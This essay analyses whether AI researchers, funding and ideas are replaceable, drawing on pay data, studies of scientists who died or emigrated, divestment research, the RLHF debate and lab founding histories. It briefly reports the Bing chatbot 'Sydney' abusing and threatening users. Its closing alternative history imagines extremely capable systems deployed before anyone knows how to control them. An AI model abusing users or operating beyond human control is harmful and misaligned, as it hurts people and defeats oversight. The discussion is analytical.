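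Over Todd's whole range, the lab loses between a third and five-sixths of the recruit's direct output if the recruit declines. This calculation assumes that the lab counts each hire as one worker, however productive they are. If the lab cared only about the total amount of research, a better recruit would displace more of the marginal worker (0.6 instead of 0.5) and the gain would be 0.6.

The 0.7 units so far are the gain to one lab. If the displaced half-worker goes to a bank, the field of AI also gains 0.7 units. But if the half-worker joins a rival lab that would otherwise have left the job unfilled, the rival gains 0.5 and the field gains 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 units, the recruit's entire output. If the rival makes room for only half of the people who come to it, it gains 0.25 and the field gains 0.95, unless the rest find work at a third lab. In general, the field gains the recruit's output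 minus the output of whoever ends up outside it.

An engineer can be replaceable at one company without being replaceable in the field. If the engineer declines a job, the lab may lose little, but AI research could still slow down, because the lab would hire from other labs, which would then be short of staff.

The effect of declining depends just as much on what the recruit does instead. The example assumes that an engineer who declines the job leaves AI altogether. If the engineer joins another lab, the field loses little or no work, and the refusal mainly determines which company gets the engineer's work. That may still matter if one company is more careful, but it is a different effect from slowing AI down.

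### Frontier labs in 2025 and 2026

At frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, pay is the most visible evidence of scarcity. In 2025 Meta made offers worth as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and rivals poached from Meta and from each other in return. Rumours of $100 million signing bonuses were probably exaggerated. According to a report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that the $100 million was some new hires' total compensation. High pay isn't limited to stars. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus puts staff costs for the third quarter of 2026 at $1.7 billion, or about $107,000 per employee per month.

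Such pay figures alone can't show that these people are irreplaceable. Employers bid pay up sharply when the elasticities of supply (e_s) and demand (e_d) are both small, because pay then has to rise a long way before anyone moves or any employer gives up. The number of jobs that one more researcher adds depends on the ratio between the two elasticities. If e_s is 0.1 and e_d is 0.3, one more researcher adds 0.75 of a job. If the values are swapped, the researcher adds only 0.25 of a job, even though pay is just as sensitive to a shortage.

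One reason to think e_d is small is that salaries cost labs little compared with computing, so a lab that wants a certain team will hardly shrink it when pay rises. Ning (宁, 2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, compares a rumoured package of 8 million yuan for a new graduate with the 52.8 billion yuan that Tencent spent on capital investment in a single quarter, which is about 6,600 times as much. Ning also argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. If so, part of a $100 million offer pays for keeping a researcher away from a competitor, and that part is a poor measure of how much research the world would lose if the researcher retired.

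For the most experienced people, though, e_s is probably smaller still, at least for a few years. People can learn to manage a very large training run only where there are enough chips for one, and few companies have that many. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article carried by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), cites a headhunter who told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that about 200 people in all of China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Higher pay can't quickly increase that number. The article also describes a much larger group below them, ordinary algorithm researchers who earn two to three million yuan a year and whose pay companies base on publications and project experience. More people can acquire those, so supply should respond more to pay, and each researcher should add fewer jobs.

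Labs also recruit from outside the industry. Zhong (钟, 2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, reports, citing The Atlantic, that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had together hired more than 80 professors from American universities over several years. If someone declines a lab's offer and the lab hires a professor instead, commercial AI loses less work, and the university loses a teacher of future researchers.

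Most of the moves that reporters describe are between labs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the twelve months before August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to data published by Fortune (2026). So at least three in five stayed in frontier AI. In China, nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model-building team, within a year, and ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that about 30 of them went to Tencent.

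A company can hire many researchers and still gain few. Ning cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150 per cent. Self-written profiles are a rough guide, and a different dataset, reported in Fortune, had Meta hiring three people for every one who left in 2025. Anthropic did better than Meta in both datasets, with 22 hires for every departure in the second.

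Growth like Anthropic's fits threshold hiring better than it fits a fixed list of posts, though a company could also grow that fast by following a plan. What happens after a candidate declines shows which kind of hiring the company is doing. Kuhn's model fits that year better if the post stays open until someone else meets the standard, and MacAskill's fits better if the runner-up promptly takes the job.

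How much work is lost when someone declines a job depends on how many acceptable candidates the employer turns away. People often cite the number of applicants instead, but that is a weaker guide. Suppose 5,000 people apply to a lab, 20 meet its standard, and it would gladly have hired 30. If one of the 20 declines, the lab can't replace them without lowering its standard. If 60 had met the standard and the lab had the budget for only 30, the next person in line would be nearly as good. 80,000 Hours noted in 2015 that employers often find it very hard to hire and that their top candidate is often much better suited than the next, which suggests that an employer can have many applicants and still be short of suitable ones.

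A person who changes labs also brings knowledge of what researchers call a model's "recipe", meaning its size, its mix of data and the many small tricks that made the training work. The 36Kr article on Wallstreetcn reports that when Zhou Chang, who had led work on multimodal models at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024, he quickly helped it make a breakthrough that became the basis of its Seedance video model. Alibaba still had whatever its remaining staff knew. A move can therefore speed up the field even though the total number of workers stays the same, because two companies now have the recipe. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

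### When the substitute is a machine

AI now does some of the work that labs hire people for, which breaks the link between jobs and output that the formula relies on. Suppose a lab can get a piece of programming done by an engineer or by AI agents at the same cost. It will then hire any engineer who accepts that rate, so e_d is very large and one more engineer means nearly one more job. But if the engineer declines, the lab runs more agents and gets the same code. The formula gives a figure close to 1 even though the engineer is almost perfectly replaceable, because it counts only human jobs. Any loss is in the computing power that the agents use and that researchers could have used for experiments.

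Automation may have the opposite effect for people who decide what the agents should work on, because the choice of experiment matters more when thousands of agents can carry it out. Axios observed in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) that the companies trying to automate AI research also prize the very few people who can direct it. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, left DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his start-up's team back.

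It isn't clear how long such researchers will stay scarce. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic has made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, and that it warns it will lose to its rivals without such AI. In July, Axios reported that some researchers thought they had a shrinking amount of time in which their expertise would command a premium. If they are right, a lab may lose work that nobody else can do when an experienced researcher declines a job in 2026, but a few years later it would need only some extra computing time to make up for the same refusal.

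## Studies of scientists who died, left or were displaced

To estimate how much individual scientists matter, economists study **natural experiments**, cases where something unrelated to the research took scientists out of a field or brought them into one. They have used sudden deaths, the Nazi purge of the universities and the collapse of the Soviet Union. They rely on such cases because nobody can rerun a year at an AI lab with one researcher missing. Comparing labs that lose people with labs that keep them can mislead, because people often leave when the work is going badly.

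### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed 5,267 faculty members at American medical schools who had coauthored papers with one of 112 eminent life scientists. These scientists had died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. The comparison group was made up of people with similar careers and past output whose eminent coauthors were still alive. The study counted each person's papers, giving more weight to those in widely cited journals. After the death, output fell by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by about 5 per cent if papers written with the star are left out. The loss took three or four years to show clearly, and the study found no sign of recovery.

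The surgeon example leaves out this kind of loss because it compares only what she and her substitute do themselves. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so a 5 per cent loss for each coauthor adds up to the yearly output of more than two people. A substitute who matched the star's own output would still not make up that loss unless they were just as useful to the same colleagues.

The coauthors lost more than the star's labor. On average they had last published with the star nine years earlier, and those who had worked with the star recently did not do significantly worse than the rest. The loss did not depend on whether the star had sat on the panels that award government research grants. It was largest for coauthors who worked on the most similar topics, and it seemed larger when the star's work was heavily cited. The authors conclude that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas,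 though they can't rule out that some stars had helped their coauthors with journal editors.

A decline among a star's coauthors could leave the field unharmed if other people take up the work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* using 452 stars who died, some suddenly and some after an illness. They defined each narrow subfield as the papers on topics similar to one of a star's recent papers. They compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 whose star was still alive, counting everyone's papers except the star's own.

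Former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfields that lost a star, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total went up:

(0.11 × −20.7) + (0.89 × 8.6) ≈ 5.4 per cent.

The study's direct estimate is a 5.2 per cent rise in the subfield's papers, with enough uncertainty that the true change could be zero. The estimate also leaves out the papers the star would have written. If those would have been more than about one in twenty of the subfield's papers, the subfield still produced fewer than it would have with the star alive.

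The new papers differed from those the star would have written. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on other literature, and mostly didn't cite the star. Their papers were also unusually influential. The number among the most cited 1 per cent of their year rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom three-quarters hardly changed. These findings support step 1 of the replaceability argument, that someone else will do the work, but count against the part of step 2 about the result being much the same.

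Very few stars could have kept newcomers out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the main grant panels and only three edited journals. But more newcomers arrived where the star had been more eminent, which suggests to the authors that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader. If they are right, a star's direct impact overstates the star's counterfactual impact even when no one else could have written the same papers, because it ignores the work that others would have done in the star's absence. The newcomers' work was presumably not all a net gain, however, since some of them would have left work in other subfields undone, as in the chains of displaced job candidates.

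### Dismissals and emigration

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports that 93 of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts by 1941.

In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared how these dismissals and Second World War bombing affected departments' output, using the fact that some departments suffered much more than others. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital, such as buildings, lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

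The German departments declined because they hired weaker scientists afterwards, according to Moser and colleagues' summary of this line of research. A university can fill a vacant chair without finding an equally good scientist, and the difference is large when many of the best candidates have gone too. Moser and colleagues also report that the decline was not caused by losing the help of nearby colleagues, a possibility Waldinger (2009) investigated in *Peer Effects in Science* by following the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. This fits the American deaths, where coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere.

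Many of the scientists Germany dismissed carried on abroad, so their work was not lost to the world. Of the 93 chemists, 26 went on to work professionally in the United States and another 26 in Britain. To measure how the émigrés affected American invention, Moser and colleagues studied 166 classes of technology in which German or Austrian academic chemists held American patents. They compared the 60 classes that included patents by émigrés to the United States with the other 106, counting patents by American inventors and excluding the émigrés' own. In the émigré classes, the yearly average rose from 149 patents per class before 1933 to 287 afterwards, compared with a rise from 218 to 249 in the others. After allowing for other differences, such as the age of the technology, they estimated the effect at 75 extra patents per class per year, or 31 per cent.

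The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, the authors used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when the chemists had no reason to pick topics for their prospects in America. The estimate rose to 71 per cent, but it became much less certain when the authors allowed each class to continue on its own earlier trend.

The growth came from inventors who were new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans already working there did not become more productive. This is good evidence that the émigrés drew people into chemistry, but it is hard to say how much any one of them did. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year, counting a patent once for every class it falls in. The émigré professors themselves took out only 157 patents in half a century. The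 26 professors are unlikely to have caused the whole increase, and "German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" uses their fields as a proxy for the fields of a broader movement that included younger chemists.

More than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (2012). In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' to those who worked on other topics. The first group became less productive after 1992. They were also more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a "home run" paper. The Soviets' papers filled the gap left by the falling output of mathematicians already in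 the country, and there was no evidence that mathematics as a whole grew much.

### Why some gaps close and others don't

Chemistry gained inventors when skilled foreigners arrived, but American mathematicians fared worse. Moser and colleagues suggest that the mathematicians were competing for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. If so, a newcomer's paper would take the place of someone else's. The patent office doesn't limit the number of patents it grants, so an émigré's patent doesn't prevent an American from getting one.

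The results also depend on whom a study counts. Borjas and Doran focused on established mathematicians. If Moser and colleagues had looked only at established inventors, they would have missed the growth, because it came from new ones. The two studies of deaths also differ in whom they count. Looking only at the star's coauthors would suggest that the star was irreplaceable, while looking only at outsiders might suggest that the death was good for science. For a person deciding whether to slow AI down, the field's total output matters most, and it changes much less than the output of either group.

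The supply of substitutes explains much of the difference between the American deaths and the German dismissals. One death leaves nearly all the other candidates in place, while the dismissals removed many good scientists at once, including people who might have filled the vacancies. An engineer who quietly turns down a job is therefore more like a scientist who died, and a large group that refuses together is more like the dismissed scientists, provided its members leave the field. If they all join a rival lab, they are more like the chemists who went to America.

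None of these studies followed ordinary engineers. The stars in the life sciences came from roughly the top 5 per cent of their profession, and the German data cover university scientists. Azoulay and colleagues expected that the deaths of "humdrum" coauthors would have smaller effects, but they didn't measure them. With that caution, the results suggest the following for an AI lab:

| Evidence | If a leading researcher leaves the field | If an average engineer leaves the field |
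|---|---|---|
| Coauthors of dead stars (Azoulay and colleagues) | People working on similar problems do less for years, including some at other labs | Colleagues hardly notice; the main loss is the engineer's own work |
| Subfields of dead stars (Azoulay and colleagues) | The leader's circle does less, and newcomers make up for it with different ideas | No wave of newcomers, because nobody was avoiding a challenge to the engineer |
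| Dismissed scientists (Waldinger) | A lasting loss to the lab if it can hire only weaker people | A very small loss while good candidates remain |
| Émigré chemists (Moser and colleagues) | Fewer people enter the researcher's specialty | Little effect on who enters |
| Soviet mathematicians (Borjas and Doran) | Others use the freed posts and resources, so the total falls little | Almost complete replacement where posts are fixed |

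In a lab of 1,000 people, the engineer is 0.1 per cent of the staff. If the effect Waldinger measured shrinks in proportion, losing the engineer would lower the lab's output by roughly 0.002 standard deviations. No study could detect an effect that small, but it isn't zero, and the lab would close if all 1,000 people left.

### From university science to AI labs

Both studies of deaths include warnings about expensive equipment. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where the cost of equipment can leave only a handful of large teams. Frontier AI is much closer to particle physics than to biomedical research in this respect. A biologist with a new idea can enter a dead rival's subfield with an ordinary grant, but an outsider needs a very large number of chips to train a frontier model.

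Limited computing power makes people within a lab easier to replace. Suppose a lab has fifteen good proposals for large experiments but only enough computing power to run ten a year. If a leading researcher leaves and takes two of the chosen ten ideas along, the lab runs the next two on the list and loses only the difference in value between the two pairs. That difference could still be large if the researcher was the only person who knew which experiments were worth running. If the lab has more computing power than good ideas, it has nothing to run in place of the two lost experiments and loses their full value.

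Waldinger compared the effects of losing a tenth of the scientists and losing a tenth of the facilities in university departments of the 1930s and 1940s. A frontier lab depends far more on its equipment, and one that lost a tenth of its chips would probably have to cancel some training runs, so his comparison with bombing doesn't prove that people matter four times as much as chips. His finding about recovery may carry over better, since a lab can order new chips more easily than it can find another person who has led a large training run.

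Pay adjusts much faster in AI than it did in German universities. A lab that loses a leading researcher can make a huge offer to another within weeks, so it may recover sooner than a German department did. But hiring from a rival doesn't replace the lost researcher for the field as a whole.

Scientists who died are also a poor comparison for the many researchers who move from one frontier lab to another. The émigré chemists are a better comparison, because the country they left lost them and the country they joined gained both their work and the newcomers they attracted. Researchers who retire, or who move to work that doesn't make models more powerful, are more like the scientists who died.

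The effects in these studies also took years to develop. The coauthors' decline took three or four years to show, the newcomers needed about five to make up for the collaborators' lost papers, and the gains from the émigré chemists peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s. Replacements may therefore arrive too late to matter for a model due next year. But the loss may also still be small by then, because colleagues can keep using a leading researcher's last ideas for some time after the researcher is gone.

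## Founding a lab: would the money and ideas have gone elsewhere?

The founder of an AI lab has no runner-up for comparison, so it is more practical to ask separately whether the lab's money, people and ideas would have gone into the same work anyway. The answers can differ, since a lab's engineers might have spent the same years training models at Google, while its donors would have given their money to hospitals.

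### How much of the money is new

Let c be the **diverted share**, the fraction of the money a lab raises that would otherwise have paid for the same kind of work at other organisations. Then

new money = amount raised × (1 − c).

Suppose a lab raises $1 billion to build more powerful models, and its investors would have put 70 per cent of that into other companies doing the same thing (both numbers are invented). With c = 0.7, the founding adds

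$1 billion × (1 − 0.7) = $300 million.

The other $700 million would have paid for similar research under different management, so only $300 million is new money. Blaming the founder for the whole billion overstates the new money more than threefold, but the founder can't dismiss the $300 million by saying that investors would have backed somebody else.

The value of c depends on what counts as the same kind of work. If an investor would otherwise have funded self-driving cars, the money counts as diverted when the category is "AI" but as new when it is "large language models". People worried about the most capable systems should use the narrower category, so c is lower and more of the money counts as new.

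The formula also assumes that the rivals simply go without the $700 million. In practice, a company that loses one investor looks for another. Let r be the share of the missing money that rivals make up from people who would otherwise have invested outside AI. Then

new money = amount raised × (1 − c × (1 − r)).

If the rivals replace half of the money they lost, the founding adds $650 million. If they replace all of it, the founding adds the full $1 billion, even though 70 per cent of the lab's investors would have funded AI anyway.

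So if capital is easy to replace, investors and founders are in opposite positions. An investor who refuses to fund a lab changes little, because another investor takes the same place. But a founder who draws investors away from a rival does the rival little harm, for exactly the same reason, and the new lab comes on top of what was there before. Founders who say that money is plentiful, and that their lab therefore made no difference, have this backwards. (They have a better case if the new lab takes so many customers from the old ones that investors no longer want to fund them.)

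### When investors walk away

Economists have studied how easily one investor replaces another by looking at divestment, the sale of shares in companies the seller considers harmful. Somebody else buys the shares, and the company has as much cash as before. Divestment can still hurt the company by lowering its share price. New investors then expect a higher return on each dollar, which raises the company's cost of capital and makes projects that were barely worth doing no longer worthwhile.

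Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate the size of that effect from three quantities. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2 per cent of American stock market wealth, and they avoid about a quarter of firms. The returns on those firms move very closely with those on the rest of the market, so other investors will buy the unwanted shares for a tiny discount. The avoided firms' cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point), or $44,000 a year on $1 billion. Socially conscious investors would have to make up more than 80 per cent of the market for divestment to have a significant effect. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, they add that using a trade group's much higher count of such investors raises the figure only to 8 basis points.

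AI labs mostly raise new money. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable new project changes little, because plenty of other investors will step in. Funding a project that is expected to lose money changes much more, because nobody seeking a return would have done it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its first backers could expect no return. They announced a commitment of $1 billion, but according to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Such donors should be much harder to replace than the later investors, who stood to make money.

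Musk did turn out to be replaceable as a donor, at least for a while. When he withheld funding during an argument over control in late 2017, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. But the lab was already running by then, and it is easier to find a new donor for an existing lab than to find the first donor to start one.

Oh, Huber and Gormsen (2025), in *Climate Capitalists*, report that since 2016 green firms have perceived their cost of capital as 1 percentage point lower, more than 200 times the effect of 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen find. These perceptions matter because managers use them to choose projects. But governments also became more concerned about the climate in those years, so investors' preferences may explain only part of the gap. Economists also disagree about how strongly share prices respond to buying and selling. Some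 have estimated that an extra dollar put into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars, far more than standard models predict. But van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2025), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, argue that common methods for measuring this response can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from coal. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied the effects of bank policies to lend less to coal companies. A coal firm whose usual banks had policies one standard deviation stricter issued 20 per cent less debt a year, with little sign that it found the money elsewhere. These firms' power plants were also more likely to close.

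Yet an American attempt to do much the same thing to other industries failed. Under Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the Department of Justice pressed some banks to drop payday lenders, firearm dealers and other legal but disreputable businesses. The University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed* describes a study of more than 5,600 firms, which found that the targeted banks cut the credit lines of small and medium-sized firms by about 10 per cent. The firms switched banks, and *Defunding Controversial Industries* reports that most replaced the lost credit in full on similar terms and that their investment didn't change.

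Green and Vallee attribute the difference largely to the number of lenders that withdrew. Choke Point covered a small set of banks, while the banks that left coal had supplied 60 per cent of the industry's debt. Coal companies also depend on banks that know them well, and changing banks is costly.

A single venture fund that turns down a frontier lab is like a Choke Point bank. Far fewer companies can supply both billions of dollars and the chips to spend them on, and if several of those companies refused at once, the coal result would be the better guide. The same evidence bears on r. A new lab may set a rival back for years by winning over its main supplier of computing power, but takes almost nothing from the rival by winning over one of its many small backers.

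### An idea somebody else would have had

Ideas are replaceable in a different way from money. If someone else would later have had the same idea, the first person's contribution is how much sooner the idea came, plus any difference in how the two would have used it.

The case debated in most detail is **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF). People rate several answers from a model, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and the start of 2021. He wanted AI systems to do what people would approve of on reflection, and thought researchers needed a basic version working before they could study how it would fail. Critics in the AI safety community replied that he had helped make AI useful, and therefore profitable, and had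 brought dangerous systems closer.

In a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* after publication, Christiano (2023) estimated how much he had sped up AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had sped it up most, but not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by "a few tenths of a percent" over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

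He had two main reasons for such a low figure. First, he thought that training models on good answers written by people worked nearly as well as RLHF. Second, the more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, as someone who would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good.

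Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed with nearly all of this in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had published in 2020, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. He also doubted that others would have done the same work. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other lab focused on capabilities to set up its own RLHF process was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He argued that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have left RLHF alone if somebody had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. This is a good objection, because a substitute who shares your motives may decline the work for the same reasons you would.

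Christiano answered that ChatGPT caused a shock mainly because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and he thought a version trained on well-written dialogues would have had much the same effect. The public would have caught on anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so ChatGPT would have sped up public interest by at most a few months. But OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 as well. If Habryka is right that people would not have wanted the product without RLHF, then GPT-4 without it would not have shown the public how good language models were either.

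The two came closer to agreement once they had settled what they were measuring. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano accepted. They then estimated how much later artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks and Habryka eight to sixteen, partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does. These estimates are for a whole company's product release, so they should not replace Christiano's estimate of a few days, which was for one person's research.

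A few weeks later Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that abused and threatened some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the closest substitute for RLHF produced a chatbot no company could sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. He noted that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while earlier models that also lacked RLHF did not. The episode shows that training on examples could go badly wrong when a large company did it in a hurry, but since neither of them knew how Microsoft had trained the model, it can't show how good a careful attempt would have been.

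Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work did neither good nor harm, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and he thought this was the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. His position is consistent, provided that RLHF was not what was holding AI back. A method can arrive a year early, giving safety researchers an extra year to study it, while powerful AI arrives only days early because chips were the main constraint. The work then does both good and harm, in different amounts. His argument is weakest on ChatGPT, because if RLHF did bring in billions of dollars, that money also helped to pay for the chips.

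### OpenAI

Altman proposed the lab to Musk in 2015, arguing that AI was coming anyway and that Google would otherwise get there first. Google had most of what it needed. Its researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it had more money and computing power than any start-up. Training a transformer to predict the next word of a very large amount of text was a natural next step, and somebody would surely have taken it if Alec Radford had not done so at OpenAI. Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA, by early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A prototype like this is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim that a rival product was already in development.

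Part of the case on the other side comes from Google itself. Sergey Brin, one of its founders, told an audience at Stanford in December 2025 that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little and not taking the work seriously enough in the years after the transformer paper (transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said Google did not scale up its computing power for such models and was "too scared" to release a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as adding that "OpenAI ran with it". Brin is looking back on a race that Google was losing for a time, and his account may flatter the company by implying that it could have won if it had tried. Still, he describes a failure of judgment that money would not have fixed.

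Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reaches a similar view from case studies of models like GPT-3. Smaller developers mainly lacked computing power. DeepMind and Google's other AI labs seem to have been held back by not realising how useful such models were, or how predictably they improve with size. The report estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have needed about six months to find something equivalent, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than the trend in computing power at the time would have predicted. DeepMind was apparently already working on forerunners of its own large model, Gopher, but the first developer to announce a model comparable to GPT-3 was the South Korean company Naver, a year after GPT-3 appeared.

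The six-month estimate covers only the effect of the publication. It assumes that OpenAI existed, had already shown GPT-2 publicly in 2019, and then kept quiet. Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-2 either, so the delay might have been much longer. But its researchers would have worked elsewhere. Sutskever left Google to help found the lab, and if he had stayed, he might have talked Google into scaling up earlier than it did. The effect of the founding is therefore more uncertain than the effect of the publication, and probably larger.

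People often run the founding together with what the company did years later. In December 2015 the founders had no plan to build a giant language model. OpenAI's own account is that they realised only in early 2017 how much computing power they would need, and that this would cost billions of dollars a year. Each later decision has its own alternative:

| Decision | The alternative | Estimated effect |
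|---|---|---|
| Founding OpenAI (2015) | No OpenAI, with its people and donors elsewhere | No comparable estimate; probably more than the effect of publishing GPT-3 |
| Publishing GPT-3 and the research behind it (2020) | OpenAI keeps the results to itself | About six months until another developer finds an equivalent |
| Releasing ChatGPT (2022) | OpenAI never releases it | AGI one to four weeks later (Christiano) or eight to sixteen (Habryka) |

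Adding the rows together would count the same events twice, because OpenAI could not have released ChatGPT if it had never existed. Founding OpenAI also didn't settle its later choices, since it could have published less or waited to release ChatGPT. Someone deciding whether to start a lab therefore has to estimate what it will do under people they may not control. Musk, for example, had left OpenAI more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

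### Anthropic

Anthropic looks like a much clearer case of diversion, because its founders, including Amodei, were already building language models at OpenAI and would presumably have continued if they had stayed. On that view, the diverted share of its people is close to 1, and its founding in 2021 mostly moved existing work to a new company.

Founding the lab may even have slowed progress at first. Demis Hassabis has said that Google merged its two AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, in 2023 partly because "Even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Fortune, 2026). If splitting one company's chips between two projects holds both back, splitting one company's staff and potential investors between two companies could do the same. Each company has to pay for its own training runs, and both learn the same lessons from many of them.

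The opposing argument is that the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic did not want to stay, so they would not necessarily have kept working there if Anthropic had not existed. Some might have gone to universities or to safety work that makes models no more powerful. Investors who wanted a stake in a leading lab could have tried to buy one in OpenAI, but a cloud company competing with Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, had an obvious reason to prefer a different lab. The diverted share could therefore be high for Anthropic's staff and a good deal lower for its capital. Anthropic also started far behind and caught up. Some critics in the safety community think this happened because its staff took the prospect of superhuman AI more seriously than researchers elsewhere did. If so, they contributed ideas that the older labs would not have acted on so soon.

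Critics also argue that Anthropic's split from OpenAI intensified competition so much that it led to other companies, such as Inflection, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, and Musk's xAI. Defenders reply that both would have been founded anyway once ChatGPT came out.

The evidence on xAI favours the defenders. When Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, three years before Anthropic existed, he said Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one inside Tesla. In early 2023 he started recruiting for a new lab to build an alternative to ChatGPT. Anthropic seems to have added little to a motive that was already strong. It is much less clear that xAI would exist without OpenAI, since Musk's quarrel with OpenAI gave him a reason to compete with it.

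The reply about ChatGPT cannot apply to Inflection, which started in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Its founders may have been responding to GPT-3, to Anthropic's success in raising money, or to neither. Suleyman had been running AI projects for a decade and Hoffman had been funding them since at least 2017, so they already knew the field, but Anthropic's example may have helped persuade investors. A second start-up raising large sums for language models is some evidence that there is room for a third. If Anthropic made Inflection easier to fund, part of Inflection's capital belongs in an estimate of what Anthropic added.

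### A history without the founders

These comparisons remove one lab at a time, but in an alternative history posted on the EA Forum in 2025, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In this history, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman about the dangers of AI, and senior researchers such as Hinton never start to worry.

Researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies still develop the transformer to improve translation, and large language models first appear as an unglamorous service that cloud companies sell to businesses. Investment grows much more slowly than it did in reality. The public discovers language models only in 2025, when they take over office work. Because nobody is worried about catastrophe, hardly anyone pays for safety research or for training on human preferences, and companies fix failures one at a time, as each one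 starts to cost them money. Around 2027 the companies finally notice that bigger models work much better. By then chips are cheap and plentiful, so they scale up very quickly and put extremely capable systems to work inside their own businesses before anyone has thought about how to control them.

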